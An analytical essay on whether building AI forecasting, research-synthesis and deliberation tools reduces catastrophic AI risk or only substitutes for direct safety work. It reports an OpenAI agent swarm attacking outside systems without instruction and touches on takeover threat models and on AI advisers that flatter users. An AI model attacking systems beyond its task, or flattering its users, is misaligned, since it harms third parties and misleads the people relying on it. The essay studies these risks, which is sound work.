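# Is building AI reasoning tools a comfortable substitute for reducing catastrophic AI risk?

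## What the work is and what the charge says

AI reasoning tools are AI systems that help people judge what is true, what will happen or what to do. They include forecasting programs, research assistants that summarise scientific papers, and software that helps people reach agreement. Supporters often call the field "AI for epistemics", where epistemics means how people form beliefs and how reliably they get them right. Several organisations entered the field out of concern about catastrophic AI risk, the chance that advanced AI leads to mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The charge against them is that building these tools is a comfortable substitute for reducing that risk. On this view, people build the tools because the work is tractable, pleasant and measurable, but they would lower the risk more by doing something else.

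80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, lists loss of control, engineered pandemics and extreme concentration of power among the dangers from AI in *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*. Work aimed at these dangers themselves, called direct risk work, comes in three kinds. Technical alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on noticing when they do not. AI governance deals with the rules and institutions around the technology; GovAI, a research body in this area, takes in newcomers through three-month placements such as its *Winter Fellowship 2026*. The third kind is advocating for safety rules to the public and to lawmakers. One such campaign, which Gabriel Alfour originated for the group ControlAI, starts from the premise that most policymakers have never heard of the extinction risk, as he explained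 in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026).

Reasoning tools are less directly connected to all this. In *Project ideas* (2024), an article on the website of the research group Forethought, Lukas Finnveden argued that very few people want an AI system to seize power, so most of the risk comes from people who underestimate it. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden used the term "unforced errors" for disasters that the people in charge did not want and would have avoided if they had judged the danger correctly. If Finnveden is right about where the risk lies, trusted analysis that arrives in time should prevent some of these disasters.

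### Three tools

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary frontier model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a "scaffold". *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a scaffold as a program that leads the model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to hand part of the job to a subagent. In spring 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus collected predictions from 173 such bots on 297 questions. Typical ones were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, outside bot makers competed for $50,000, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions for comparison.

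Research synthesis means working out what the existing studies on a question show as a whole. The company Elicit sells software that searches more than 138 million papers and writes reports from them, with citations that let the reader check each claim. In *How can AI support responsive and rapid research scoping and evidence synthesis* (2025), NIHR HAPRU, a British health-policy research team, tried to repeat a 2025 review using Elicit. The review covered ways to promote physical activity among older, disadvantaged people, a subject on which income, ethnicity and gender all matter. The team noted that some government and health bodies already use the software, although its reliability is still unknown.

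Deliberation tools help people with different interests or values to argue and decide together. One small example is Norma, by Jeff Fossett of the Plurality Institute and Jesse Bryant, a doctoral candidate in sociology at Yale. The Cosmos Institute, which funds Norma, says in *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* that it identifies the moral values behind political claims. Two neighbours arguing over a housing plan might learn from such a tool that one cares mostly about fairness and the other about keeping promises to existing residents. Proposed tools are much more ambitious. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an article for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2025) imagined negotiation software that simulates thousands of hours of bargaining and tests a vast number of possible agreements before proposing one.

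### Who works on them

Qureshi saw only a handful of projects building tools of this kind, while billions of dollars were going into more general AI agents.

Forethought has made the most ambitious case for expanding this work. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposed that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be speeding up AI applications that lower the risk, and that more than half might reasonably do so later. The 30% covers more than reasoning tools. It also includes software that automates alignment research and systems that detect dangerous pathogens, which address the danger directly. 80,000 Hours is less enthusiastic, grading the area "sometimes recommended". It would like a few hundred more people in the area but warns that some of the work will have very little impact.

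The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) pays people to start work in this field. In the summer of 2025, its twelve-week *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for pilot projects that the foundation thought "could be decisive in averting existential risk". Someone apparently writing for FLF told a reader of Forethought's newsletter that the foundation was considering more fellowships but had not decided, and that several of the 2025 projects were continuing, some with its support. In 2026 FLF ran a competition, *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs*, for ways of using AI to build trustworthy knowledge bases, and in October it announced more than $200,000 in awards.

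Elicit is a business, and its position is more awkward. It grew out of Ought, a research lab that Jungwon Byun, now Elicit's chief operating officer, co-founded in 2019 to scale up good reasoning. Its April 2026 investor update, *What's going on in AI?*, lists existential risk from misaligned AI among the dangers that society is not on track to address. But Elicit has so far concentrated on health economics, which mostly means estimating for drug companies how cost-effective a medicine is. About 30% of the twenty largest pharmaceutical companies have enterprise agreements with it. Elicit conceded to its investors that, apart from some help against AI-generated biological threats, this is not the most central domain for managing the arrival of advanced AI. It intends to expand into policy and government, but the Research Agent users it described in August 2026 still worked mainly in and around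 the drug industry, on jobs such as designing trials and researching patents.

The Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, studies how well people and machines predict. It runs a forecasting test called ForecastBench. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems now do about as well on the test as people with exceptional forecasting records. In a reply to Marcus Abramovitch's post *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, the institute's chief executive said most of its spending has gone to forecasts about AI, including AI's economic effects and its effect on biological risk, or to automating forecasting research. Metaculus runs a comparable test, *FutureEval* (2026), and publishes studies of what makes a forecasting bot work.

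### The charge

Set out as an argument, the charge has five premises:

1. Better judgement is not what mainly stands between humanity and safety.
2. People choose this work because it is easy to make progress on.
3. Its measures of success do not track the risk.
4. People choose it because it is pleasant.
5. It takes people and money away from direct risk work.

The conclusion is that building AI reasoning tools is a substitute for reducing catastrophic risk and not a contribution to it.

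Someone who accepts the premise about judgement will probably say that companies and governments race because of money and rivalry, and that an accurate forecast changes neither. Qureshi grants part of this. Sometimes people misread the facts, and sometimes they know about a problem and still fail to act or coordinate, so the field also includes tools for negotiating agreements and checking that the parties keep them. The argument that forecasts cannot stop a race therefore addresses only half the field. To dismiss the other half, a critic would also have to explain why better ways of reaching agreement would fail.

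The proponents themselves supply evidence that the work is easy. Forethought recommended the area as "more tractable than much other work", and added that many people can contribute in parallel, whereas in politics they compete for a small number of levers. Elicit told its investors that health economics rests on clinical data in a way that the hardest decisions about geopolitics and alignment do not, and that this was probably an advantage because it makes the problem easier to work on. Tractability, meaning how much progress additional effort produces, is ordinarily a good reason to choose a problem. It becomes a complaint only when combined with the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easy to look although what one wants is probably elsewhere. The disagreement is therefore about where the risk reduction lies, and the proponents' preference for tractable work cannot settle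 that.

The complaint about measurement starts from a real difficulty, which is that nobody can observe how far the chance of human extinction fell last year. Builders therefore rely on proxies, measurable things that stand in for the outcome they care about. Metaculus scores predictions about car deliveries. Elicit tests its agent on pharmaceutical decisions and measures what share of the key considerations it raises (76.7%, against 68.8% for Claude Opus 5 Max). FLF built its competition around the origins of COVID-19, the fear that a particle accelerator might create a black hole, and whether eggs are good for you. None of the three concerns AI. FLF chose them for their variety because it wanted methods that generalise, and it told entrants that judges would also try the methods on other difficult cases. That is a sensible way to test a general tool, but it doesn't show whether a tool that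 sorts out the evidence on eggs would change what an AI company does under pressure from a competitor. The charge depends on the claim that it would not.

The premise about lost people and money concerns displacement, meaning the direct risk work that goes undone because the people or money went to reasoning tools. The amount varies by case. An engineer who leaves an advertising firm to build a forecasting bot displaces none, while one who leaves an alignment team may displace a good deal. If building the tools displaces no direct risk work, there is little reason to call it a substitute.

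Even if every premise is granted, it does not follow that the work contributes nothing. Suppose a forecasting tool lowers the risk slightly, but the same money spent on alignment research would have lowered it more. The tool would be a poor use of the money, but still a contribution. A critic would have to show that better judgement makes no difference at all, which is much harder to argue than that poor judgement is not the main obstacle.

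No published text found so far makes this charge against AI reasoning tools specifically. Qureshi answers other objections, namely that companies will build the tools anyway, that the work may bring dangerous AI sooner, and that people may misuse the results. Three writers each make part of the charge about other kinds of work, but none makes the whole argument. Abramovitch argues that forecasting and prediction markets are fun and feel useful, but have achieved little for the money spent on them and draw money away from other causes. John Wentworth thinks people in alignment research drift towards problems on which they can make progress. Alfour accuses AI policy organisations of avoidance, saying they protect their respectability when they should be telling people plainly about extinction.

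### The value claim and the motive claim

The charge combines two claims that need different evidence, and either could be true without the other. The value claim is that building reasoning tools reduces catastrophic risk less than the same effort would elsewhere. The motive claim is that people choose this work because it is comfortable.

Either the motive claim or the value claim can be true without the other, as two invented engineers show. Ana loves prediction contests and joins a forecasting project because it sounds like fun, without comparing it with anything else. Two years later, a government consults the system, learns that an AI deployment it was about to approve is far more dangerous than its officials believed, and calls it off. Nothing else Ana could have done would have lowered the risk as much, so the motive claim is true of her but the value claim is false of the project.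 Ben would much rather be doing mathematics. After reading the arguments about unforced errors, he reluctantly decides that he can do the most good by building evidence-synthesis software, and he spends two dull years on a product that only drug companies buy. He would have achieved more in alignment research, so the value claim is true of his work, but he didn't choose it for comfort.

Testing the value claim requires estimating the work's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, and comparing that with the impact of direct risk work. How people felt about the job doesn't matter for this test. The motive claim depends on which options people considered, what they would give up, and whether they would leave if the evidence went against them. People can also have motives other than comfort and impact, such as revenue.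 Elicit told its investors that it cannot start with problems that lack good revenue potential, which explains its drug-company customers at least as well as a preference for pleasant work does.

A funder can decide on a grant by assessing the value claim alone, unless the only estimate of the project's value comes from the people who enjoy working on it. In that case, the motive claim also matters.

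## Whether better judgement would reduce catastrophic AI risk

The value claim depends heavily on the first premise of the charge, that better judgement is not what mainly stands between humanity and safety. Finnveden, writing for Forethought in 2024, took nearly the opposite view, blaming most of the danger on unforced errors, and put a rough number on it. If people in general were going to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk, Finnveden's own estimate of the chance of a takeover would more than halve. (People are well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.)

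This is a personal estimate, and it concerns a world in which people already judge the risk well. Turning it into a reason to build software takes several more steps. AI will eventually do much of the research, forecasting and explaining that people base their beliefs on, and it could leave them better or worse informed. Finnveden could imagine AI companies working continuously on forecasting and strategic analysis and sharing the results with other institutions, but could just as easily imagine them putting nearly everything into technical research. Finnveden conceded that finding both futures imaginable might only reflect ignorance.

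An early push might also have lasting effects. People with poor methods for finding the truth are badly placed to pick better ones, so bad judgement tends to persist. They are also more willing to invest in a new method while they still expect its results to support their views. A minister might welcome an AI forecaster in a quiet year, confident that its forecasts will support government policy, and find it awkward to drop when they don't. Finally, the tools have to reach the right people. Finnveden thinks these are above all the frontier AI companies and governments, whose decisions will matter most when the most powerful systems first appear.

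*AI Tools for Existential Security*, which Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt wrote for Forethought, also argues that when AI is advancing quickly, getting a tool a few months earlier can be enough to change whether a danger or the protection against it arrives first. Market forces will produce most valuable AI tools soon after they become possible, so nobody should hope to bring one forward by decades. The possible gain may be a few weeks or months for tools with the most obvious buyers, and could be many months or even years where buyers are scarce or the use is hard to picture. Suppose an AI company will be able to hand all its research over to AI systems in June, and the first forecasting system good enough to estimate the consequences will be ready in September. Speeding up the forecasting system by four months would let the company's directors consult it before they decide.

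Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested several ways of doing this. Developers can collect training data for the task, build tests for others to aim at, and write the scaffolding before the underlying models are ready. They can also persuade whoever controls the computing power to use some of it for protective purposes. The pair stressed that people can usually do these things without asking anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may take a consensus. This advantage applies mainly to building the tool. Getting a cabinet office or an AI company to rely on it requires their consent, much as a treaty requires the consent of its parties.

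Finnveden also had reservations about much of the work that the argument might seem to support, because a lot of what improves AI judgement today will stop mattering within a couple of years, either because larger models will do the same thing unaided or because companies with more money will do it better. Finnveden therefore preferred projects that scale with computing power, such as getting AI systems to write thousands of forecasting questions and then check the answers. Finnveden's example of a project too narrow to count was a tool that automatically finds and combines randomised trials of medical treatments, which is close to what Elicit's customers in the drug industry want.

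### From a tool to a lower risk

A reasoning tool lowers the risk only if a whole series of things goes right. The size of the reduction can be written as a product:

*risk at stake × chance that the tool reaches a decisive group in time × chance that the group believes it × chance that the belief changes a decision × share of the risk that the decision removes*

A decisive group is one whose choices can noticeably change the risk, such as the people who run a leading AI company or the officials who advise a president. Each chance is conditional on the previous steps having succeeded. For example, the chance of belief is the chance that the group believes the tool, given that it has the tool.

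In an example with invented numbers, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%. A new forecasting tool has a 5% chance of reaching a decisive group in time, a 30% chance of being believed if it does, and a 20% chance of then changing a decision. The changed decision would remove a quarter of the risk. The tool therefore lowers the risk by 10% × 5% × 30% × 20% × 25% = 0.0075 percentage points, from 10% to 9.9925%.

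If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, reducing its probability by 0.0075 percentage points would save 600,000 lives on average. That would justify a large budget if nothing better were available, but the value claim is that something better is available. The same formula applies to some direct risk work, such as briefing a minister, because the advocate also has to reach the right person in time, be believed and change a decision.

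The result depends heavily on the guesses. The table shows the example alongside an optimistic and a pessimistic case, all with invented numbers.

| Term | Example | Hopeful | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at stake | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Tool reaches a decisive group in time | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Group believes it | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Belief changes a decision | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| Share of the risk removed | 25% | 40% | 25% |
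| Reduction, in percentage points | 0.0075 | 0.16 | 0.000125 |

The hopeful estimate is 1,280 times the doubtful one, although both start from the same risk and no single term differs by more than a factor of twenty. Two sensible people could easily disagree this much without either holding an extreme view on any term.

Finnveden's argument mostly supports a high value for the last term, because it attributes more than half of takeover risk to misjudgement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt address whether a tool can arrive in time. Critics who think officials listen to people and ignore software will put the chance that officials believe the tool close to zero. If they think companies understand the risks of racing and race anyway, they will also put the chance that belief changes a decision close to zero.

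By Finnveden's estimate, good judgement throughout society might halve the risk. If the risk is 10%, that would remove five percentage points, more than 600 times the reduction from the tool in the example. A single tool can provide only a small fraction of that benefit.

The formula leaves out the harm these tools could do. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warned that better coordination tools could help a small clique take and keep power. A government could also make a mistake by trusting an unreliable forecaster. The formula also assumes that nobody else would have built the same tool, which is doubtful for some of these products.

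### Is the shortage one of knowledge or of will?

The people in charge may already be able to find out everything they need to know, and lack only the will to act on it. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie (2026) argued that another hour of work now does more good in advocacy than in research. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and told readers to discount the argument accordingly. The post is about AI safety and policy research in general, and mentions reasoning tools only near the end.

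Its first piece of evidence is that companies and governments are not taking precautions they already know about. SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies on how they manage risk, has given none of them a higher score than Anthropic's 35%. A company that copied every good practice in the industry would still score only 59%. Governments still do not require firms that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, although experts have recommended it for years. Segerie also quoted Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who knows of about forty measures, none apparently very hard, that would together remove much of the problem of misaligned AI. Shlegeris has become much less optimistic about how many of these measures companies have the time or appetite for. One reader recalled that the list was meant for AI of roughly human ability and might not work for superintelligence. Segerie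 accepts that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, and sees this as a reason for more political will, which would provide the time to find out.

Segerie used estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, also a safety researcher, to show how much the will to act might matter. Greenblatt's "Plan D" roughly describes the world as it is, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place, and he put the risk of an AI takeover there at about 45%. "Plan A" is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown, for which he first estimated a risk of about 7%. He has since raised that figure to about 19%, and commented under the post that the benefit depends a lot on how well governments carry out the plan. With the new figure, moving from Plan D to Plan A would remove about 58% of the risk, down from 84%. These are one researcher's guesses, and Segerie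 relied on them only for the direction of the effect.

According to Segerie, the field puts its effort in the wrong place. Green-Lowe of CAIP, a Washington advocacy group that failed to get funding, estimated that AI governance in the United States has 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. CAIP had its own reasons to think advocates were scarce, but researchers would still outnumber advocates even if the estimate were fairly biased.

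Segerie's finding that "takeover" appeared in only one of the 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance mostly reflects a narrow search. CeSIA searched for exact words, and also found "cyber" in 518 submissions and "superintelligence" in 15. A reader then had Claude check every submission for discussion of losing control of AI, in any words, and it counted 108. Segerie replied that losing control and human extinction are different concerns. Of 64 submissions that CeSIA's software had tagged as discussing AI systems with their own goals, only about nine were about extinction or permanent human disempowerment. So fewer than 1% of all submissions seem to have raised these outcomes explicitly, and about 7% raised the loss of control that might lead to them.

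Segerie thinks that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and that most of those who run AI policy do not believe the danger exists. Segerie describes four levels of political will. At the first, policymakers know that serious people see a big problem. At the second, they are convinced of it themselves. At the third, they push for safety, and at the fourth, they do so even when they have to sacrifice something. In the international meetings Segerie has attended, at least a third of the policymakers had not reached the first level. About forty members of the US Congress have talked publicly about human-level AI or loss of control, and Segerie counted roughly three at the fourth level.

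The two lower rungs concern what people know and believe. Officials who have never heard the argument, or who wrongly dismiss it as science fiction, are misjudging the danger, and any disaster that follows would be an unforced error in Finnveden's sense. Segerie and Finnveden also arrive at similar reductions in risk. Finnveden estimates that the risk would fall by more than half if people judged it well, and in Greenblatt's revised figures it falls by 58% if governments act seriously. These are different quantities, and nobody has measured either. Even so, Segerie's evidence supports the complaint that software is the wrong remedy for this particular failure of judgement, not the premise that judgement is a side issue.

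That complaint has considerable merit. Segerie expects AI to become excellent at forecasting but doubts that it will matter, because forecasters with strong records have already raised the alarm and most people did not care. On this view, AI can automate research, but the slow process of people reaching a consensus will not speed up by default. The reaction to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, fits this view. Segerie found that the model helped start conversations about cybersecurity in ministerial offices, but these went no further, and officials asked whether it was all hype. They remained suspicious of Anthropic and wanted someone they trusted to tell them that the underlying trend was real.

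That suspicion is a particular problem for reasoning tools because many of them run on models from American AI companies. Segerie mentioned a related observation by the policy writer Dean Ball that people in some diplomatic circles hear talk of human-level AI as an American imperial idea. An official who distrusts Anthropic's warnings is unlikely to trust the same warnings from a forecasting program that runs on Anthropic's model, Claude.

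The evidence that meetings work better is limited. ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers are the most systematic attempt so far. Segerie cited an experiment by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. This is a very small shift, though such conversations are among the best methods of persuasion researchers have tested. Segerie concluded that half an hour with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing unless other people keep repeating the message. This is an argument for many more advocates, but it also means that each additional meeting has a small effect. A critic who dismisses a tool because it is unlikely to change anyone's mind has to apply the same standard to meetings.

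Advocates can also be wrong about what persuades people. A professional lobbyist who largely agreed with Segerie described a Social Change Lab trial of about 3,500 people, in which reading about AI-enabled warfare made participants more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did. Segerie wants more research like this and more demonstrations of risk. All of Segerie's presentations to policymakers now include one such demonstration, an experiment on "agentic misalignment" that shows how dangerously frontier models can behave.

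The two approaches can therefore work together. Finnveden suggested that impressive demonstrations of AI forecasting could make people take AI more seriously even if the tools soon became obsolete, but had some doubt about whether any particular demonstration would matter much compared with people's general impression of how clever AI is. An adviser could take a good forecast or evidence summary to a minister, who may trust the adviser personally in a way they wouldn't trust software. In terms of the formula, the adviser improves the chance of reaching the right people, and the tool might improve the chance that they believe what they hear. But if Segerie is right that advocates already have enough good material and too few people to present it, adding another adviser would help more than building another tool.

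### Leaders who state the risk and race anyway

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has heard the argument, so ignorance of it cannot explain his behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to. He worried that in six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely.

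The second essay announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files needed to copy it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than a hundred technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*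 (StanislavKrym, 2026).

The pause in pretraining is much less substantial as a delay to dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, used its model to estimate that the pause pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group suspects that the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because the company's research continues during the pause.

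Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even the delay from a 60-day wait, which Amodei has proposed as a rule for the whole industry, falls well short of the extra "year or two" that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

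These estimates measure only delay, not whatever the hundred reassigned staff achieve or the value of better security, which was the stated reason for the pause. Still, it is sobering that a leader who describes the danger so plainly has caused so little delay.

Amodei and his critics disagree partly about facts. Amodei believes that with the right choices the risks can become "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. If Amodei came to agree, his present policy would be hard to defend. A forecaster both men trusted could in principle help resolve this disagreement, but AI forecasters are hardest to test on this kind of question. Finnveden noted that for events more than a year away, developers will have no record of right answers to train a system on, so they will have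 to rely on human feedback and lessons from shorter-term forecasts.

Another part of the problem is coordination. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 over a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Amodei signed it, as did several of Anthropic's other founders, listed in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. These people are not underestimating the risk in any simple way. Each company may reasonably fear that if it slows down alone, it will lose its influence and the race will continue without it. A catastrophe that happened this way would not be an unforced error, because everyone could have judged the danger correctly and still have been unable to stop the race.

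Finnveden's argument does not cover that case. Negotiation and verification tools might help once governments want an agreement, but they can't make governments want one. Forecasting has some use even here, because a race depends partly on what each side believes about the others. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to reach a deal with China, and resume only if the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. Anyone carrying out that plan would badly need an accurate forecast of what China would do.

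Self-interest may also limit how much better forecasts change people's beliefs. Anthropic's shares began trading eleven days before the second essay appeared, after the largest public offering on record had raised $81 billion, as Ortutay reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that Amodei has to believe that good practice and moderate caution will make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify the company's strategy. Mowshowitz may be wrong about Amodei, but a better forecast is unlikely to change a belief that someone holds because their strategy depends on it. Finnveden acknowledged that political and self-serving incentives distort what people believe, and that these incentives will not disappear by themselves.

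Even so, evidence did influence Amodei. In 2023 he thought that slowing AI made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. By September 2026 he had changed his mind because, he said, AI had begun to speed up its own development sharply and OpenAI's swarm had attacked outside systems. So the view that leaders simply ignore evidence is too cynical. But he was persuaded by events he had watched, some of them inside his own company, and he does not credit any forecast or summary of the literature. In the formula's terms, he received the evidence, believed it and changed a decision. The last term, the share of the risk that the decision removed, was very small, at least if one counts only the delay.

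### Who will ask, and is there time?

Powerful people also might not ask a reasoning tool the right questions. Presidents, billionaires and heads of AI companies have always been able to hire clever assistants, but few have asked them how to prevent human extinction. They ask how to win elections, cure diseases or make money, and they might ask cheaper and cleverer assistants the same things.

The objection is partly overstated, since governments do pay for research on nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The user of a good tool also wouldn't need any ideas about catastrophic risk, only enough curiosity to ask. But users who ask might not act on the answer. If the honest answer were that the danger is severe and the remedy very expensive, many users would ask for a milder answer.

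One answer is to build AI advisers that raise the subject themselves. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 post whose main author signs as Ben, describes AI systems that would analyse policy for decision-makers throughout society. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion were likely, with AI systems improving their successors faster than people could follow, a sound adviser would notice and warn against it without being asked. Ben compares such an adviser to a doctor, who serves a patient's health even when the patient would rather hear something else.

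Ben describes three ways this could go wrong. AI companies, whose models most advisers would run on, have a reason to train those models not to express concern about AI development. The models might also flatter their users. And if different groups consult different advisers, the cautious groups may hold back while the others race ahead. Ben explains this last danger using game theory. Advice that everybody trusts could keep AI development a "stag hunt", in which everyone does best by cooperating and each player wants to cooperate if the others will. If only some people trust the advice, AI development could become a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do.

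A commenter on the post argued that AI systems become superhuman where data and feedback are plentiful, as in coding and mathematics, but lag in philosophy and long-range strategy, the areas where an adviser on the intelligence explosion would most need skill. If closing that gap required systems that learn as efficiently as people do, successfully building wise advisers might bring dangerous AI closer.

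The record of human forecasting is also discouraging, since organisations have known for years how to assign probabilities to questions that matter to them and keep score, but most don't. Finnveden guessed that these methods help, but not enough for an outsider who uses them to beat an experienced professional who doesn't, and that professions change their habits slowly. Finnveden thinks AI forecasters should be adopted more easily, because people already expect AI systems to be scored and because AI's advantage over human experts will eventually become too large to ignore. This is plausible, but adoption may come too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk.

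The most serious doubt is whether reasoning tools could improve governments in time. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likened political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. If large institutions need at least three years to change how they make decisions, even with AI to help them, the tools would have to be good enough at least three years before AI could cause a catastrophe.

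Some well-informed people think there is much less time than that. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably become able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has warned of a possible takeover within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Others expect slower progress, but anyone who accepts these forecasts should doubt any plan that begins with reforming a civil service.

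Advocacy has the same problem. Segerie was encouraged that governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in four years. He was also encouraged that the number of members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control has been doubling about every five and a half months. If that trend continued, half of Congress would have discussed these topics by about October 2027. They would still have to pass legislation, and on the shorter forecasts AI would already be doing its own research by then.

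Short timelines also both strengthen and weaken the argument for bringing tools forward. As Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt pointed out, each month gained is worth more when AI changes so much in a month. But people also have fewer months to learn to trust the tool. Small groups that can act quickly are the most likely to do so in time. The most obvious are the leaders of AI companies, one of which has just put off a training run because its leaders decided to. Finnveden recommended starting projects on AI forecasting and advice inside those companies, partly because outsiders may eventually have no access to the best models, and expected governments to be harder to work with at first. Drug companies and forecasting tournaments are very different settings, so a tool first used there would have to reach the leaders of AI companies quickly.

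## When working where progress is easy is a mistake

Builders of reasoning tools get plenty of data and quick feedback from drug companies and forecasting tournaments, but much less of either from the people who run AI companies and governments. A critic will suspect that so much of the work happens where it does because data is plentiful and feedback is quick there, and will probably call this the streetlight effect.

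The name comes from a joke in which a policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight. After a while the policeman asks whether this is where he dropped them. The man says he dropped them in the park, but the light is better here. People have told this version since at least the 1920s. In an undated Persian story, Nasreddin, a comic figure of Islamic folklore, loses a ring in a dark room and searches the yard for it.

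In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the joke to criticise social science, because he thought "the principle of the drunkard's search" spoiled much of the research on human behaviour. He was partly criticising other philosophers, who had built tidy formal accounts of scientific reasoning without asking whether these helped anyone understand what scientists do. The linguist Noam Chomsky has told the same joke to make almost the opposite point, that scientists look where the light is because they have no other choice.

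Someone with a sound preference for tractable problems considers both how likely the answer is to be in a given place and how likely a search is to find it if it is there. The streetlight effect occurs when people consider only how easy the search will be, like the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because he can see better there and ignores where he dropped them.

### The first hour and the second

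Suppose the man is less sure than in the joke, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the keys are under the lamp and a 90% chance that they are somewhere in the dark. Searching the right place for an hour would find them 90% of the time under the lamp, but only 5% of the time in the dark.

| | Under the lamp | In the dark |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the keys are there | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that an hour finds them if they are | 90% | 5% |
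| Chance that the first hour succeeds | 9% | 4.5% |
| Chance that the keys are there after a failed hour under the lamp | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| Chance that the next hour succeeds | 1% | 4.9% |

He should start under the lamp, even though he thinks the keys are probably elsewhere, because he is twice as likely to find them in an hour there as in an hour in the dark. But if he searches well and finds nothing, the keys are very unlikely to be under the lamp, and he is about five times as likely to find them in the next hour if he searches in the dark.

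The mistake is to stay where progress is easy. If the man has ten hours to look for his keys and spends them all under the lamp, he has a 10% chance of finding them. If he spends them all in the dark, he has a 36% chance. One hour under the lamp and nine in the dark give him a 42% chance. Compared with that split, skipping the lamp lowers his chance by 6 percentage points, and never leaving it lowers his chance by 32.

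How long he should search under the lamp depends on how likely he first thought it was that the keys were there. With these figures, another hour is worthwhile as long as that chance is above about 5%. If he had started at 50%, a failed hour would lower it to 9%, and he should search there for one more hour. So two reasonable people who started with different estimates can disagree about whether he should leave after the same failed search.

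The man's mistake is easier to notice than a researcher's because he knows he has found nothing. Researchers who look in the wrong place usually find something, such as a publishable result or a paying customer, and can easily mistake it for progress toward their goal.

### When a modest success stops the search

A moderately good discovery can be worse for a search than a bad one. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) showed how this can happen even when everyone behaves rationally. In one of their examples, five people choose among five projects, then choose again after seeing everyone's first results. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. Any number of people can share a good project without reducing its value.

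If nobody knows what any project is worth at the start, the five spread out, and each can expect to earn about 14.6 over the two rounds. Now suppose everyone learns beforehand that one project is worth 6. Someone who chooses it twice earns 12 for certain. Someone who tries an unknown project while the others choose the known one can expect only 11.4, even with the option of switching to the known project in the second round. So all five choose the known project, nobody discovers a 15, and each earns 12 instead of an expected 14.6. An explorer would also have helped the other four, but would have received no reward for that.

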